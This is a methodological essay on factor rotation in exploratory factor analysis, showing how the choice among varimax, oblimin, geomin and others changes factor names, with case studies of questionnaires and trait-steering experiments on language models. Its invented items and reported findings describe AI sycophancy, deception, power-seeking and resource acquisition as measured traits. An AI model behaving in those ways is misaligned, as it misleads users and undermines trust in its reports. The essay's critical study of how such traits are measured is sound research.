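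The search ends when no small turn of the axes improves the criterion. The result may be only a local optimum, better than any nearby solution but worse than one further away. The standard precaution is to repeat the search from many random starting positions and keep the best result.

It is unclear how many starts varimax needs, because Weide and Beauducel published two different answers. Their preprint, *Varimax rotation based on gradient projection* (2018), simulated data with perfect simple structure. Ten starts were enough for three components, but even 500 were not enough for nine components with 100 respondents. In the 2019 article, using more than ten starts did not improve the results further, and for data with a single clear optimum the results matched those of SPSS in 86 of 96 conditions. The article does not explain the change. The preprint gives the gradient formula for oblique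 rotation, while the article gives the one for orthogonal rotation, so the program may have caused the earlier problem.

The 2019 result also fits better with other work. Fukasaku and colleagues used computer algebra to find every stationary point (a rotation at which the criterion's slope is zero) of varimax and three related rules, and they found only one maximum in most of their trials. Varimax can have local optima, and *Local Minima and Factor Rotations in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Nguyen and Waller, 2021) includes an illustration. According to Hattori and colleagues, however, nobody had reported one in an empirical study by 2017.

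Geomin is much more prone to local solutions. Hattori and colleagues rotated three classic data sets from 100 random starts each. The table gives the number of local solutions they found besides the best one.

| Data | ε = .02 | ε = .01 | ε = .001 | ε = .0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 ability tests, three factors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 24 ability tests, four factors | 0 | 0 | 12 | 83 |
| Thurstone's boxes, three factors | 3 | 3 | 7 | 16 |

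The box data are useful because the correct factors are known. Thurstone measured the height, width and length of 30 boxes and calculated 26 variables from them, such as height times width squared. With ε at .01, the best geomin solution recovers the three dimensions. The next best has a criterion value of 3.82, compared with 3.28 for the best, and its factors have congruences of only .66, .66 and .74 with the correct ones. On a scale that Hattori and colleagues quote, values above .92 are good and values below .68 are "terrible". The searches ended in local solutions more often than in the best one, so an analyst who ran geomin once would probably have got the wrong factors.

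In the 24 ability tests, a factor's meaning can change from one solution to another. *Online Appendices to Multiple Local Solutions and Geomin Rotation* (Hattori, Zhang and Preacher, 2017) prints six solutions for ε = .001, and the article reports 12 local ones. In the best solution, memory tests such as object–number and word recognition load highest on the fourth factor, while a test of visual perception loads .68 on the first factor and .04 on the fourth. In another solution, the visual perception test loads .36 on the first factor and .62 on the fourth, and a spatial test called "flags" shifts with it, so "memory" would be a poor name for the fourth factor. However, Mplus uses a larger ε for four factors, and at ε = .01 all 100 searches agreed.

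The solution with the best criterion value is not always the right one. In simulations, Hattori and colleagues found that the best solution in the population can correspond to a local optimum in a sample. They therefore advise analysts to examine the local solutions too, and consider 100 random starts enough to find them. Mplus uses 30 random starts by default.

### Clean and complex loading patterns

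All of these criteria agree when some orthogonal rotation gives perfect simple structure. That rotation maximises quartimax, varimax and every criterion between them, according to a theorem that Fukasaku and colleagues take from Bernaards and Jennrich. Quartimin also reaches its minimum of zero there. Fukasaku and colleagues prove that there is no such guarantee, even for a single criterion, for patterns that follow only Thurstone's looser rules.

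They then simulated the cases in between. Starting with nine items and three factors in perfect simple structure, they added random numbers between −1 and 1 to the 27 loadings, one at a time. They repeated this with 50 sets of random numbers and two orders, rotated every table by four orthogonal rules, and counted the loadings below .10. Quartimax produced more near-zero loadings than varimax, which surprised them because varimax is much more popular. Some stationary points other than the optimum had even simpler tables, especially under varimax. These results describe only how simple the tables look, because there was no true pattern to recover once the noise was added. The simulation did not include oblique rules.

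Hattori and colleagues cite a simulation by Sass and Schmitt (2010) in which geomin estimated loadings without bias when the true pattern had simple structure. In their own appendices, they compare two versions of geomin, with ε at .01 and at .001, on simulated samples from clean and complex patterns. They count the versions as agreeing when their best solutions match on every factor, with congruences above .92. When communalities varied widely, the versions agreed in 99.1 per cent of samples of 500 based on the nine ability tests, where each test belongs clearly to one factor. For the boxes, where most variables combine two or three dimensions, agreement fell from 68.7 per cent in samples of 60 to 13.6 per cent in samples of 500. When all the box variables had high communalities, however, the two versions agreed in every sample of 500.

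Geomin also differs from other rules on the box data. An oblique version of varimax gave the same solution from all 100 starts, but its factors did not correspond to height, width and length. Consistency across starts is therefore not evidence that a solution is right.

A small calculation shows how mixed items lead the criteria to different solutions. Suppose the true factors are uncorrelated, two items load .80 on the first factor only, two load .80 on the second only, and two mixed items load .50 on both. Without normalisation or sampling error, the criteria give the following solutions.

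| | True pattern | Varimax | Quartimin | Geomin, ε = .01 | Geomin, ε = .0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loadings, clean items | .80, 0 | .80, 0 | .81, −.07 | .80, −.03 | .80, 0 |
| Loadings, mixed items | .50, .50 | .50, .50 | .46, .46 | .48, .48 | .50, .50 |
| Correlation between factors | 0 | 0 | .17 | .08 | .01 |

Quartimin moves the axes closer together because this lowers the penalty for the mixed items by more than it raises the penalty for the clean ones. The estimated factors then correlate even though the true factors do not. With two more mixed items, the estimated correlation rises to .25. Geomin with a small ε stays almost exactly on the true axes, although a small ε also produces the most local optima in larger problems. Varimax is correct here because the true factors happen to be uncorrelated, as it assumes.

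When the groups of items do correlate, varimax produces misleading cross-loadings, which can affect which items remain in a questionnaire. Finch notes that test developers may revise or remove items that load on several factors. The four items that share a general factor have cross-loadings of .35 after varimax and zero after quartimin. A developer applying Contreras's cross-loading limit of .30 would remove all four after varimax but none after oblimin.

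## How a change of rotation changes a factor's name

The cutoff used to select a questionnaire's items also determines which items the analyst reads before naming a factor. The six items in a plane, in three pairs 25 degrees apart, are enough to show the consequences. The items and their loadings are invented, so they illustrate how rotation can change a factor's name, not how often it does so in practice.

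Suppose the analyst uses the same cutoffs as Contreras (.40 for the main loading, .30 for cross-loadings) and names each factor after the items that meet them. No formula determines the names. In *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity*, a study of people, the researchers rotated their questionnaire factors with oblimin and then agreed on labels by discussing the items that loaded most strongly.

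The table gives each item's loadings on the two factors under four rotation rules. The quartimax and unrotated solutions share a column because quartimax leaves the axes where they are. Oblimin uses γ = 0, and geomin uses ε = .0001.

| Item | Unrotated, quartimax | Varimax | Oblimin | Geomin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I agree with users even when I think they are wrong. | .725, −.338 | .752, .274 | .814, −.021 | .801, −.001 |
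| I give up a correct answer when a user objects. | .725, −.338 | .752, .274 | .814, −.021 | .801, −.001 |
| I keep my disagreement with a user to myself. | .800, 0 | .566, .566 | .437, .437 | .441, .441 |
| I do not let users notice my doubts about their plans. | .800, 0 | .566, .566 | .437, .437 | .441, .441 |
| I give reasons that are not my real reasons. | .725, .338 | .274, .752 | −.021, .814 | −.001, .801 |
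| I claim to have checked things that I have not checked. | .725, .338 | .274, .752 | −.021, .814 | −.001, .801 |
| Correlation between the factors | 0 | 0 | .67 | .64 |
| Items that stay | hidden-disagreement pair | sycophancy pair, deception pair | sycophancy pair, deception pair | sycophancy pair, deception pair |
| Likely names | "reticence" | "sycophancy", "deception" | "sycophancy", "deception" | "sycophancy", "deception" |

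On the unrotated axes, the sycophancy and deception items all have a cross-loading of .338, just over the limit, so only the two items about hiding disagreement are left. "Reticence" would be a fair name for what they share. The second factor has no loading as high as .40, so the analyst has nothing to name it after.

After varimax, the rule removes those two items because they load .566 on both factors. It keeps the four items it removed before, which suggest the names "sycophancy" and "deception". The reported differences between these models therefore change from reticence to two more alarming traits. Oblimin and geomin lead to the same four items and the same two names as varimax, but their factors correlate strongly.

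The limit on cross-loadings matters as much as the rotation here. Raising it from .30 to .35 keeps all six items on the first unrotated factor, which then looks like "dishonesty towards users". Lowering it to .25 removes every item from the varimax solution. Neither change affects the oblimin solution, whose outer items have almost no cross-loadings.

### When the items lie slightly closer together

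The names also depend on small details of the data. Suppose the sycophancy and deception items lie 20 degrees from the hidden-disagreement items instead of 25. The correlation between a sycophancy item and a deception item then rises from .41 to .49, and the correlation of either with a hidden-disagreement item rises from .58 to .60. With 100 respondents, a correlation of .41 has a standard error of about .08, so chance alone could produce a change from .41 to .49.

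Varimax still places its axes 45 degrees either side of the hidden-disagreement items. The sycophancy items are now 25 degrees from their nearest axis, which gives them loadings of .725 and .338, and the deception items have the same loadings in reverse. The hidden-disagreement items still load .566 on both factors. The rule therefore discards all six items. (With arrows of length .80, the outer pairs pass only if they lie more than about 23 degrees from the middle pair.)

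Quartimax again leaves the unrotated axes unchanged, but the outer items' cross-loadings are now only .274. All six items pass on the first factor, and its name changes from "reticence" to "dishonesty towards users".

Oblimin allows factors to correlate, so the factor axes can stay close to the items as the items move closer together. The outer items load .81 on their own factor and −.01 on the other, so both pairs still meet the loading cutoff and the factors keep their names. The correlation between the factors rises to .78.

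An analyst can get a single broad trait, two closely related traits or no usable items from the same set of correlations, depending on the rotation. An analyst who got no usable items would probably try another rotation. If the paper then reported only the rotation that produced usable items, readers could not tell that the factor names depended on it.

### Two models change places

Rotation can also change which model appears to have more of a trait. Suppose that in the original example, with the pairs 25 degrees apart, model X scores 1.0 on the first unrotated factor and −0.5 on the second, while model Y scores 1.1 and 0.6. Turning the axes gives the other scores in the table.

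| Factor | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Unrotated, general factor | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Unrotated, second factor | −.50 | .60 |
| Varimax "sycophancy" | 1.06 | .35 |
| Varimax "deception" | .35 | 1.20 |
| Oblimin "sycophancy" | 1.12 | .76 |
| Oblimin "deception" | .71 | 1.25 |

Y scores slightly higher than X on the general factor, but X scores much higher on varimax sycophancy. X's lead on oblimin sycophancy is about half as large, because the oblimin axis lies closer to the deception items, so Y's high tendency to deceive also raises its sycophancy score.

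The same thing happens if the analyst follows Contreras and averages the answers to the retained items. On the unrotated axes, these are the two hidden-disagreement items, and the model predicts .80 for X and .88 for Y, in standard deviations above the mean. After varimax, the sycophancy scale consists of the other two items, and the model predicts .89 for X and .59 for Y.

These rankings are compatible. X gives in to users more, and Y hides its disagreement slightly more. Treating either ranking as the order of the models on "dishonesty" in general would be a mistake.

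### Four ways a label can change

In the first comparison, between "reticence" and the pair "sycophancy" and "deception", different items passed the cutoff. This is the most direct way for a label to change, and readers cannot see it in a paper that lists only the items that stayed. Contreras's cutoffs removed 140 items and left the factor called "Boldness" with 10, so losing or gaining a few would change it more than "Responsiveness", which has 29. A reader could use a full table of loadings, including those of the discarded items, to rotate the factors again and check whether either list changes.

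A label can also change when a general factor splits into narrower ones or narrower ones merge. In the version with the pairs 20 degrees apart, quartimax gives a general factor, "dishonesty towards users", which oblimin splits into two traits. A reader who overlooks the correlation between those two could take the oblimin table as evidence against a general tendency to deceive. Contreras describes Responsiveness as a broad "good assistant" factor that draws on 11 of the 12 kinds of behaviour the items were meant to cover. Because its content is so varied, it is a natural factor to check for a split under another rotation.

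In the third kind of change, the factors keep their names but the correlation between them changes. Sycophancy and deception are uncorrelated under varimax and correlate at .67 under oblimin, so a paper could report that the two traits are unrelated or closely related, depending on the rotation. The zero comes from varimax, which requires uncorrelated factors, rather than from the answers. We can check this by ignoring the factors and averaging the two items of each pair. The two averages correlate at .50, whichever rotation the analyst used to select the items.

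The two "sycophancy" factors also differ in meaning, although they share a name. The varimax sycophancy axis must stay at a right angle to the deception axis, so it lies 20 degrees beyond the sycophancy items, on the side away from deception. It therefore partly measures being sycophantic without being deceptive. The oblimin axis runs almost through the sycophancy items. The two factors correlate at .93, which is close enough to treat them as the same variable for most purposes.

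Finally, reflection, the reversal of a factor's signs, can turn "deception" into "honesty". This is harmless if the scores are reversed too. Y's varimax score of 1.20 on deception becomes −1.20 on honesty, and Y is still the more deceptive model. The factor's correlation with sycophancy in the oblimin solution also changes from .67 to −.67. But if the analyst renames the factor without reversing the scores, Y appears to be the more honest of the two models.

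Contreras aligns every item with the sign of its loading before averaging, so that a higher score always means more of the named trait. The names describe the high end of each factor. "Guardedness", for example, refers to caution and refusing ambiguous requests. If its direction were reversed, the same factor might be called "permissiveness", and readers could mistake it for a different finding.

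### Eysenck's axes and Gray's

In personality psychology, two theories put different axes, with different names, through the same plane. Hans Eysenck described people by extraversion and neuroticism (a tendency towards emotional instability). *On the shoulders of giants* (Pickering, Cooper and colleagues, 2013) recounts that he found neuroticism in a factor analysis of a medical checklist for soldiers who had broken down during basic training. One factor separated two types of symptoms, and the other reflected how disturbed the soldiers were.

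Eysenck's student Jeffrey Gray proposed in 1970 that psychologists should rotate Eysenck's dimensions of extraversion and neuroticism. One new axis, anxiety, lies between neuroticism and introversion, and Gray explained it as sensitivity to signals of punishment. The other, impulsivity, lies between neuroticism and extraversion and reflects sensitivity to signals of reward. Eysenck's dimensions then become mixtures of Gray's, with extraversion as the balance between the two sensitivities and neuroticism as their combined strength.

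Descriptions of Gray's proposal differ on the angle between the anxiety and neuroticism axes. Zinbarg and Revelle (1989), in *Personality and Conditioning*, give 45 degrees, while Pickering and Corr (2008), in *J.A. Gray's Reinforcement Sensitivity Theory (RST) of Personality*, give about 30. Pickering and colleagues describe anxiety as roughly two parts neuroticism to one part introversion, or about 27 degrees. The angle affects what the factor names imply about a person. Someone one standard deviation above average on both extraversion and neuroticism has exactly average anxiety if the angle is 45 degrees, but is .37 standard deviations above average in anxiety if it is 30.

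Gray chose his axes for reasons outside the factor analysis. He started from animal experiments, including studies of anti-anxiety drugs and brain lesions, and asked which differences between people the same brain systems might produce. He also thought Eysenck's theory explained anxiety disorders poorly. Eysenck held that introverts acquire conditioned fears more easily, which would make neurotic introverts especially prone to these disorders. But as Pickering and Corr point out, studies of conditioning often found a link with impulsivity rather than with sociability, the core of extraversion. Impulsivity lies at a right angle to the direction in which neurotic introverts differ from other people.

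In *Factors are fictions, and other comments on individuality theory* (1983), Revelle used the dispute to argue against treating factors as causes. He wrote that Eysenck and Gray agreed about the correlations but disagreed about what they meant and which solution was theoretically simpler. If Gray was right, researchers could keep replicating Eysenck's factors without getting closer to what produced them. Zinbarg and Revelle later wrote that it was "impossible to discriminate" between the two theories "on psychometric grounds".

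They therefore looked for evidence outside the questionnaires. Both theories predicted that introverts would learn better than extraverts from cues for punishment. For cues for reward, Eysenck's theory again predicted that introverts would learn better, but Gray's predicted that extraverts would. In four experiments, people had to learn which cues to respond to and which not to. Their performance was related more strongly and consistently to impulsivity and anxiety than to extraversion and neuroticism.

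That result favours Gray's axes but does not confirm his theory. Gray expected the two sensitivities to work separately, with anxiety affecting responses to punishment and impulsivity affecting responses to reward. Instead, the effect of anxiety depended on impulsivity. High anxiety hindered learning more in impulsive people than in less impulsive people, and in two experiments it helped the less impulsive group. The results also contradicted both Gray's and Eysenck's predictions about extraversion, and Zinbarg and Revelle proposed modifying Gray's model.

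In a wider review, *The personality theories of H. J. Eysenck and J. A. Gray*, Matthews and Gilliland (1999) compared evidence from physiology, mood, conditioning and performance and found that neither theory was better overall. Gray's theory did better on learning from rewards and on the positive moods of extraverts, while Eysenck's had solid support in areas such as eyelid conditioning and explained more of the findings. They found little evidence that Gray's axes were generally better predictors. Corr (2001) continued the debate three decades after Gray's proposal with a commentary on their review, *Testing problems in J.A. Gray's personality theory*.

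Researchers also disagreed about whether the new axes should be at right angles. Eysenck used orthogonal rotation, according to a textbook outline from McGraw Hill, and Gray also meant his two dimensions to be independent. In *The relationship between Gray's and Eysenck's personality spaces*, Díaz and Pickering (1993) gave questionnaires to 171 healthy volunteers. Anxiety lay at a clear angle to neuroticism, as Gray had proposed, but impulsivity did not seem to be fully independent of anxiety. *The Behavioral Inhibition System/Behavioral Activation System Scales*, a study of Chinese university students, describes the evidence for independence as limited and cites community samples in which scores for the two sensitivities were related.

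One of Gray's axes later got a new name without being rotated. In 2000, Gray and Neil McNaughton revised the theory and assigned fear and anxiety to separate brain systems. Pickering and Corr still draw the old anxiety axis in the same place, but they label it "punishment sensitivity" because they relate it to both systems.

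## What published studies of language models did about rotation

The invented examples used Contreras's cutoffs. Contreras printed the wording and main loading of every item that met those cutoffs, so we can see how the items about sycophancy loaded in an actual rotation.

Contreras wrote 240 statements for models to rate, 20 for each of 12 kinds of behaviour that earlier research had found to vary between models, such as sycophancy, refusing harmless requests, hedging and wordiness. The 12 groups only guided the writing, and the factor analysis could combine items from different groups. The exploratory analysis used the first 15 of the 30 runs for each of 25 models from 17 developers, or 375 rows, and weighted each row by 1/15 so that every model counted once. Contreras extracted five factors by minimum residual and rotated them with oblimin. The factors explain 31.2 per cent of the variance,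 and 100 items met the cutoffs.

| Factor | Items kept | High end, according to Contreras | Answer that raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | adapts, structures, engages | disagreeing |
| Deference | 26 | stays in scope, withholds judgement | disagreeing |
| Guardedness | 16 | refuses ambiguous requests, cautious | agreeing |
| Boldness | 10 | original, confident, opinionated | agreeing |
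| Verbosity | 19 | disclaimers, preambles, offers | agreeing |

About half of the 240 statements are reversed, and Contreras recoded the answers to these before the analysis. Even so, as the last column shows, all the retained items of a factor count in the same direction on the original scale from 1 to 5. For example, a model gets a higher Responsiveness score for disagreeing with "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification", and also for disagreeing with a statement about following instructions exactly as given. A general tendency to agree or disagree with statements, whatever they are about, could produce this pattern.

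It also makes the name "Deference" a less obvious choice than it sounds. The factor's strongest item is "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question", with a loading of .62, and a model scores as more deferential by denying it. Denying that it encourages users or gives balanced assessments also raises its score. All 25 models scored between 1.01 and 1.98 on this factor, and Contreras concludes that every model rejects a deferential description of itself. But these scores also mean that every model agreed, on average, with 26 statements that mostly describe a competent and friendly assistant. An analyst who named the factor after what agreement with those statements describes might have called it "good practice".

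### Where the sycophancy items went

Nine of the 20 sycophancy items met the cutoffs, and they ended up on four factors. In the table, the "sycophantic answer" is the one a model would give if it described itself as sycophantic, so for reversed items it means disagreeing.

| Item, in short | Factor | Loading | Effect of the sycophantic answer on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not mention problems if the user is emotionally invested | Responsiveness | −.60 | lowers it |
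| Expresses agreement instead of objecting | Responsiveness | −.48 | lowers it |
| Gives the same feedback whether the user wants praise or criticism (reversed) | Responsiveness | .44 | raises it |
| Weighs a user's "that's not right" instead of backing down (reversed) | Deference | .59 | raises it |
| Gives balanced assessments to users who want reassurance (reversed) | Deference | .59 | raises it |
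| Re-examines the evidence when a user objects (reversed) | Deference | .45 | raises it |
| Softens criticism until the message is lost | Verbosity | .46 | raises it |
| Phrases disagreement so that it seems smaller | Verbosity | .44 | raises it |
| Cares more about accuracy than about being agreeable (reversed) | Guardedness | .62 | lowers it |

The loadings are for the recoded answers, so a positive loading normally means that the sycophantic answer raises the score. The Guardedness item is an exception because Contreras named the Guardedness factor after its negative end.

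The sycophancy items don't group on any one factor, and even the three on Responsiveness don't all load in the same direction. A model that hides its objections scores lower on that factor, while one that adapts its feedback to what the user hopes to hear scores higher. The items about refusing requests were less scattered, with six of the eleven that met the cutoffs on Guardedness.

It is unclear whether rotation explains the lack of a sycophancy factor. The five factors could contain a sycophancy direction that lies between the axes oblimin chose, in which case another rotation rule might find it. They may also leave that direction out. Parallel analysis suggested 19 factors, most of them small and hard to interpret, and no rotation of five factors can recover a dimension that only appears when more are extracted. Models' answers to the sycophancy statements may also have little in common.

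If the four factors are uncorrelated and each of the nine items loads only on its own factor, an axis equally close to all four factors lies 60 degrees from each. Each item's loading on that axis is half its loading on its own factor, so the strongest of the nine would load .31, below the cutoff of .40. This rough calculation ignores cross-loadings, which can be almost .30 on each of the other factors. The article's tables give only the main loadings, and several cross-loadings of that size could put the items much closer together than the calculation assumes.

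The loadings of the 11 sycophancy items that Contreras discarded would also help to settle this. Another rotation might bring the items together on one factor if they load moderately on several, but it would not if they load weakly on all five.

A deception factor was hardly possible in this study, because none of the 12 groups of items is about deceiving users.

### Two different correlations between Deference and Guardedness

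Contreras describes Guardedness as nearly independent of the other factors and reports that its correlation with Deference in the oblimin solution is .09. But Contreras also reports a correlation of −.64 between the 25 models' scores on the two scales, and does not explain the difference.

The first figure is a correlation between factors, which depends on where the axes are, as the six-item example showed. The second is a correlation between averages of answers. These averages reflect everything that affects the answers, including the cross-loadings.

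Small cross-loadings can be enough to produce such a gap. The main loadings of the retained items average .53 on both factors, after aligning their signs. Suppose that each item also has a cross-loading of −.21 on the other factor, which the limit of .30 allows. Averaging many items largely cancels their unique parts, so the scores are approximately

Deference score = .53 × Deference − .21 × Guardedness

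Guardedness score = .53 × Guardedness − .21 × Deference

If the factors correlate at .09, these scores correlate at −.63. The cross-loadings of −.21 are assumed, but they show that the two published correlations are compatible.

If the analysis had included only the 42 items on these two scales, oblimin would probably have removed such cross-loadings by making the factors correlate negatively. But it placed the axes to suit all 240 items, including the 140 that Contreras later discarded. The best axes for the whole pool are not necessarily the best for the items in the final questionnaire.

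The direction in which the items are scored may matter too. Agreeing raises a model's Guardedness score and disagreeing raises its Deference score, so a model that agrees with most statements will tend to score high on Guardedness and low on Deference. The two other large correlations between scale scores also have the signs this would produce. Responsiveness and Boldness correlate at −.63 (−.35 between the factors), and Responsiveness and Deference at .43 (.19 between the factors). A tendency to agree or disagree can't be the whole explanation, because all the other correlations between scales are weak.

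Another difference is that the factor correlation includes variation between runs of the same model, while the scale correlation uses one average per model. This probably matters less, since an analysis of the model averages gave almost the same loadings.

The −.64 figure is more relevant to anyone who uses the questionnaire, because the questionnaire produces scale scores. A model with a high Guardedness score will usually have a low Deference score. The independence of Guardedness is a property of the oblimin axes.

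### A scoring error that changed two results

The sign of a factor is arbitrary, which caused an error in this study. Higher scores on the rotated Guardedness factor meant less guardedness, so Contreras had to reverse the scores to match the factor's name.

In an earlier version of the study, Contreras averaged the recoded answers without accounting for the signs of the loadings. As a result, the six Guardedness items about refusing requests counted towards guardedness, while the other ten, mostly about a neutral and impersonal style, counted against it. The resulting score correlated at −.42 with the correct one, so models with high scores tended to be less guarded. The error did not show in the reliability figures, because Contreras had calculated them on correctly aligned items.

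The correction changed the comparison with behaviour, which is the study's main subject, but not the factors, the choice of items or the reliability figures. To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 answers to everyday prompts, had 151 people rate a sample, and had three AI models judge them all. An earlier positive correlation between self-reported Guardedness and behaviour disappeared with the corrected scores, and the correlation with the human ratings is now −.14.

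Correcting the scores weakened a result about Responsiveness. Models' self-reports correlate at .53 with the AI judges' ratings but only .18 with the human ratings, although the two sets of ratings correlate at .59. If all three measures reflected a single trait, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least .32. With the earlier scores, Contreras could formally reject the single-trait explanation. With the corrected scores, the confidence interval for the difference includes zero (−.36 to .07), so Contreras now calls the pattern suggestive.

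The study's main conclusion still holds. Self-reports barely correlate with human ratings (.09 on average over the five factors), and Verbosity is still the only factor with a sizeable correlation (.40).

The factor names also affected this comparison, even after the correction. Human raters did not see the questionnaire items and instead judged one statement per factor, which for Guardedness was that the AI "held back from fully engaging with what was asked". That statement fits the six refusal items well but the other ten less well, since a model can be impersonal and still answer in full. The near-zero correlation for Guardedness may therefore partly reflect a mismatch between the name and the items, in addition to any gap between what models report and what they do. A rotation that separated the refusal items from the impersonal ones would have produced a factor that matched the raters'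 statement more closely.

### What the robustness checks held fixed

Contreras tested the five-factor solution in several ways. Each congruence (φ) in the table is between a factor in the original analysis and the matching factor in the changed one.

| What Contreras changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction by principal axis factoring instead of minimum residual | Data, number of factors, oblimin | φ = 1.000 for every factor, same 100 items |
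| Number of factors, from five to nine | Models and answers | Five factors kept the most items and replicated best |
| Runs 16–30 instead of runs 1–15 | Models, items, number of factors | φ from .957 to .976 |
| One average per model instead of 15 runs | Models, items, number of factors | φ from .990 to .994, same main factor for 218 of 240 items |
| One developer's models left out at a time | Items, number of factors, oblimin, with axes aligned to the original solution | 90 to 100 of the 100 items kept their main factor, lowest φ = .611 |

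The first check was almost certain to pass because, as Contreras points out, the two extraction methods minimise the same quantity, and applying the same rotation to the same loadings gives the same factors.

Choosing the number of factors took more judgement. Contreras had planned to use the number given by parallel analysis but rejected the result, which was 19. A sixth factor, "Expansiveness/Openness", kept only seven items, of which two supported its name. In a shortened questionnaire with four items per factor, the comparative fit index of a strict confirmatory model fell from .864 with five factors to .734 with six. This comparison is relevant to the names, because adding a factor can split or rearrange the others. But adding a factor also changes the space that the factors span, so the comparison doesn't show how the same five factors would look after a different rotation.

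Comparing the two sets of runs tests whether the models answer consistently from one conversation to the next, and they do. The comparison provides little evidence about other models, and consistent data will give consistent oblimin factors whether or not oblimin is a good choice.

Variation in a single model's answers can produce factors of its own, and analyzing model averages removes this variation. The factors hardly changed in that analysis, so they must mostly describe differences between models.

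Contreras discusses rotation only for the check that leaves out developers, noting that oblimin can place the axes of an unchanged factor space differently when the sample changes. Contreras therefore used a target (Procrustes) rotation to bring each new solution as close as possible to the original before comparing them. This prevents a shift of the axes alone from looking like a change in the factors, but the comparison cannot show how much the axes would have moved, and perhaps the factor names changed, without the alignment.

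Even after alignment, the results depend on which models are in the sample. Without OpenAI's four models, the congruence for Verbosity drops to .611. Without Anthropic's three, the congruence for Guardedness drops to .806. For each comparison, Contreras reports the smallest canonical correlation, which doesn't depend on rotation and measures how well the least preserved direction of one factor space can be found in the other. It is .462 without OpenAI's models and .591 when only Kimi K2.5 is left out. At least one direction of the five-dimensional space is therefore poorly determined, whichever rotation is used. Contreras accordingly does not claim that the five factors are independent of this set of models.

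Neither the article nor its appendices compare oblimin with another exploratory rotation. The confirmation half uses a target rotation in exploratory structural equation modelling, but that method aims at a pattern chosen in advance, so it does not produce an alternative set of factors. Contreras may well have chosen oblimin before the data came in, since the listed departures from the preregistered plan include the extraction method and the number of factors but not the rotation. Choosing it in advance would protect against picking the rotation with the most attractive factor names, but would not show that other rotations lead to the same names.

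The comparison would be easy because Contreras has released the answers and the code. An analyst could extract the same five factors, rotate them with varimax, quartimax and geomin, and apply the same cutoffs each time. The most informative results would be which factors the nine sycophancy items load on, whether the refusal items separate from the impersonal ones, and how the correlation of .09 changes. If the factors kept much the same items, their names would not depend on oblimin. If the sycophancy items loaded on the same factor under only one rotation, readers would need a reason to prefer that rotation before accepting or rejecting a sycophancy factor.

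### Varimax on questionnaires and on judged behaviour

The 2024 varimax analysis in *LMLPA* used an adapted human questionnaire. *LMLPA* rewrote the 44 statements of the Big Five Inventory as open questions about language use and had an AI rater score the written answers, because models' ratings can change with the order of the answer options. Reversing the order in the original inventory gave a weighted kappa of only .401 (1 means perfect agreement between the two sets of answers). With open questions and a reversed list of frequency words such as "always" and "never", it was .730. The five trait names came from human psychology, so the analysis had names to test from the start, whereas Contreras had to name the factors afterwards.

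*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) also uses varimax, but on behaviour instead of self-reports. The researchers studied what else changes when a developer trains or prompts a model to show more of one trait. They tried to strengthen 24 traits, one at a time, in Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before training as an assistant) and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They used system prompts, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on demonstrations, and reinforcement learning, though not every method was available for every model. GPT-5.6-luna, another language model, then scored the altered models' answers on each trait from 0 to 100.

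In the factor analysis, each row is one altered version of a model, with 73 to 89 rows per original model, and the columns are 19 of the traits. A factor therefore describes which traits rise and fall together when someone deliberately alters a model. Hunter and colleagues extracted three factors by maximum likelihood for each original model, rotated them with varimax, and named each after its highest-loading traits. They caution that these names describe the dominant loadings rather than a shared underlying trait.

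| Factor | Main loadings, averaged over the three models |
|---|---|
| Narcissism / claimed superintelligence / risk affinity | narcissism .86, claimed superintelligence .85, risk affinity .83, power-seeking .81, sycophancy .73, claimed sentience .54, resource acquisition .51 |
| Agreeableness / caring about the user / low punitiveness | agreeableness .88, caring about the user .83, punitiveness −.68, caring about animals .59 |
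| Honesty and humility / cooperation / rule-based ethics | honesty and humility .92, cooperation .78, rule-based ethics .75 |

In these data, sycophancy groups mainly with grandiose claims and power-seeking. It has a strong loading of .73 on the first factor, but four traits load higher, so it doesn't appear in the factor's name. A reader who saw only the factor names might expect sycophancy to group with agreeableness or caring about the user.

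This is compatible with the scattered items in Contreras's study. Contreras analysed individual statements, which can load on different factors. Hunter and colleagues gave each response a single sycophancy score, so sycophancy could have only one main factor. A single score would also have been unlikely to form its own factor. The two studies also measured things that are not comparable, one model's self-reported agreement with users and another model's judged behaviour after fine-tuning.

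The three factors replicated well across models. Hunter and colleagues compared each model's factors with the average of the other two models' factors and found congruences of at least .92. When they randomly shuffled the scores of each trait, 95 per cent of the congruences were below .58. They matched the factors by similarity but did not rotate the axes to fit each other, whereas Contreras did so when leaving out developers. Varimax therefore produced similar axes in all three data sets without further rotation.

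However, the three data sets have a lot in common. Two come from versions of the same Qwen model, and all three used the same list of traits, training examples and judge. All three were also rotated with varimax, which usually produces similar axes from similar correlations. Parallel analysis supported three factors for the two Qwen models and four for Nemotron, but Hunter and colleagues used three for all three models.

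Varimax keeps the factors uncorrelated, so it may also obscure a relation between narcissism and honesty. Hunter and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which honesty-humility and narcissism correlate at about −.40 in people. In the varimax solution they belong to separate factors, and the published table omits the cross-loadings that could reveal the relation.

The fine-tuning results suggest that the two traits are related in the models too. Training a model to be honest and humble lowered its narcissism score by .59 on the study's standardised scale, close to the drop predicted from human correlations. Training a model to be narcissistic left its honesty and humility almost unchanged (−.08). A correlation between two traits or two factors has the same value in both directions, so it could not represent this difference under any rotation.

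We can get another orthogonal solution by rotating the first and third factors by 45 degrees. If we set the unreported cross-loadings to zero, narcissism loads .61 on one of the new factors and sycophancy .52, while honesty-humility loads −.65 and cooperation −.55. This factor could reasonably be called "dishonest self-promotion". It resembles a dimension that Hunter and colleagues took from human psychology for their predictions, which combines dark traits with low honesty and humility. On the other new factor, each trait's loading is the same size as on the first, but all four are positive. Narcissism and humility therefore go together, and the factor has no obvious name.

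That is a fair argument for the original axes, on which each trait has one clear factor. But it is based on simplicity rather than fit, and it depends on the cross-loadings being close to zero.

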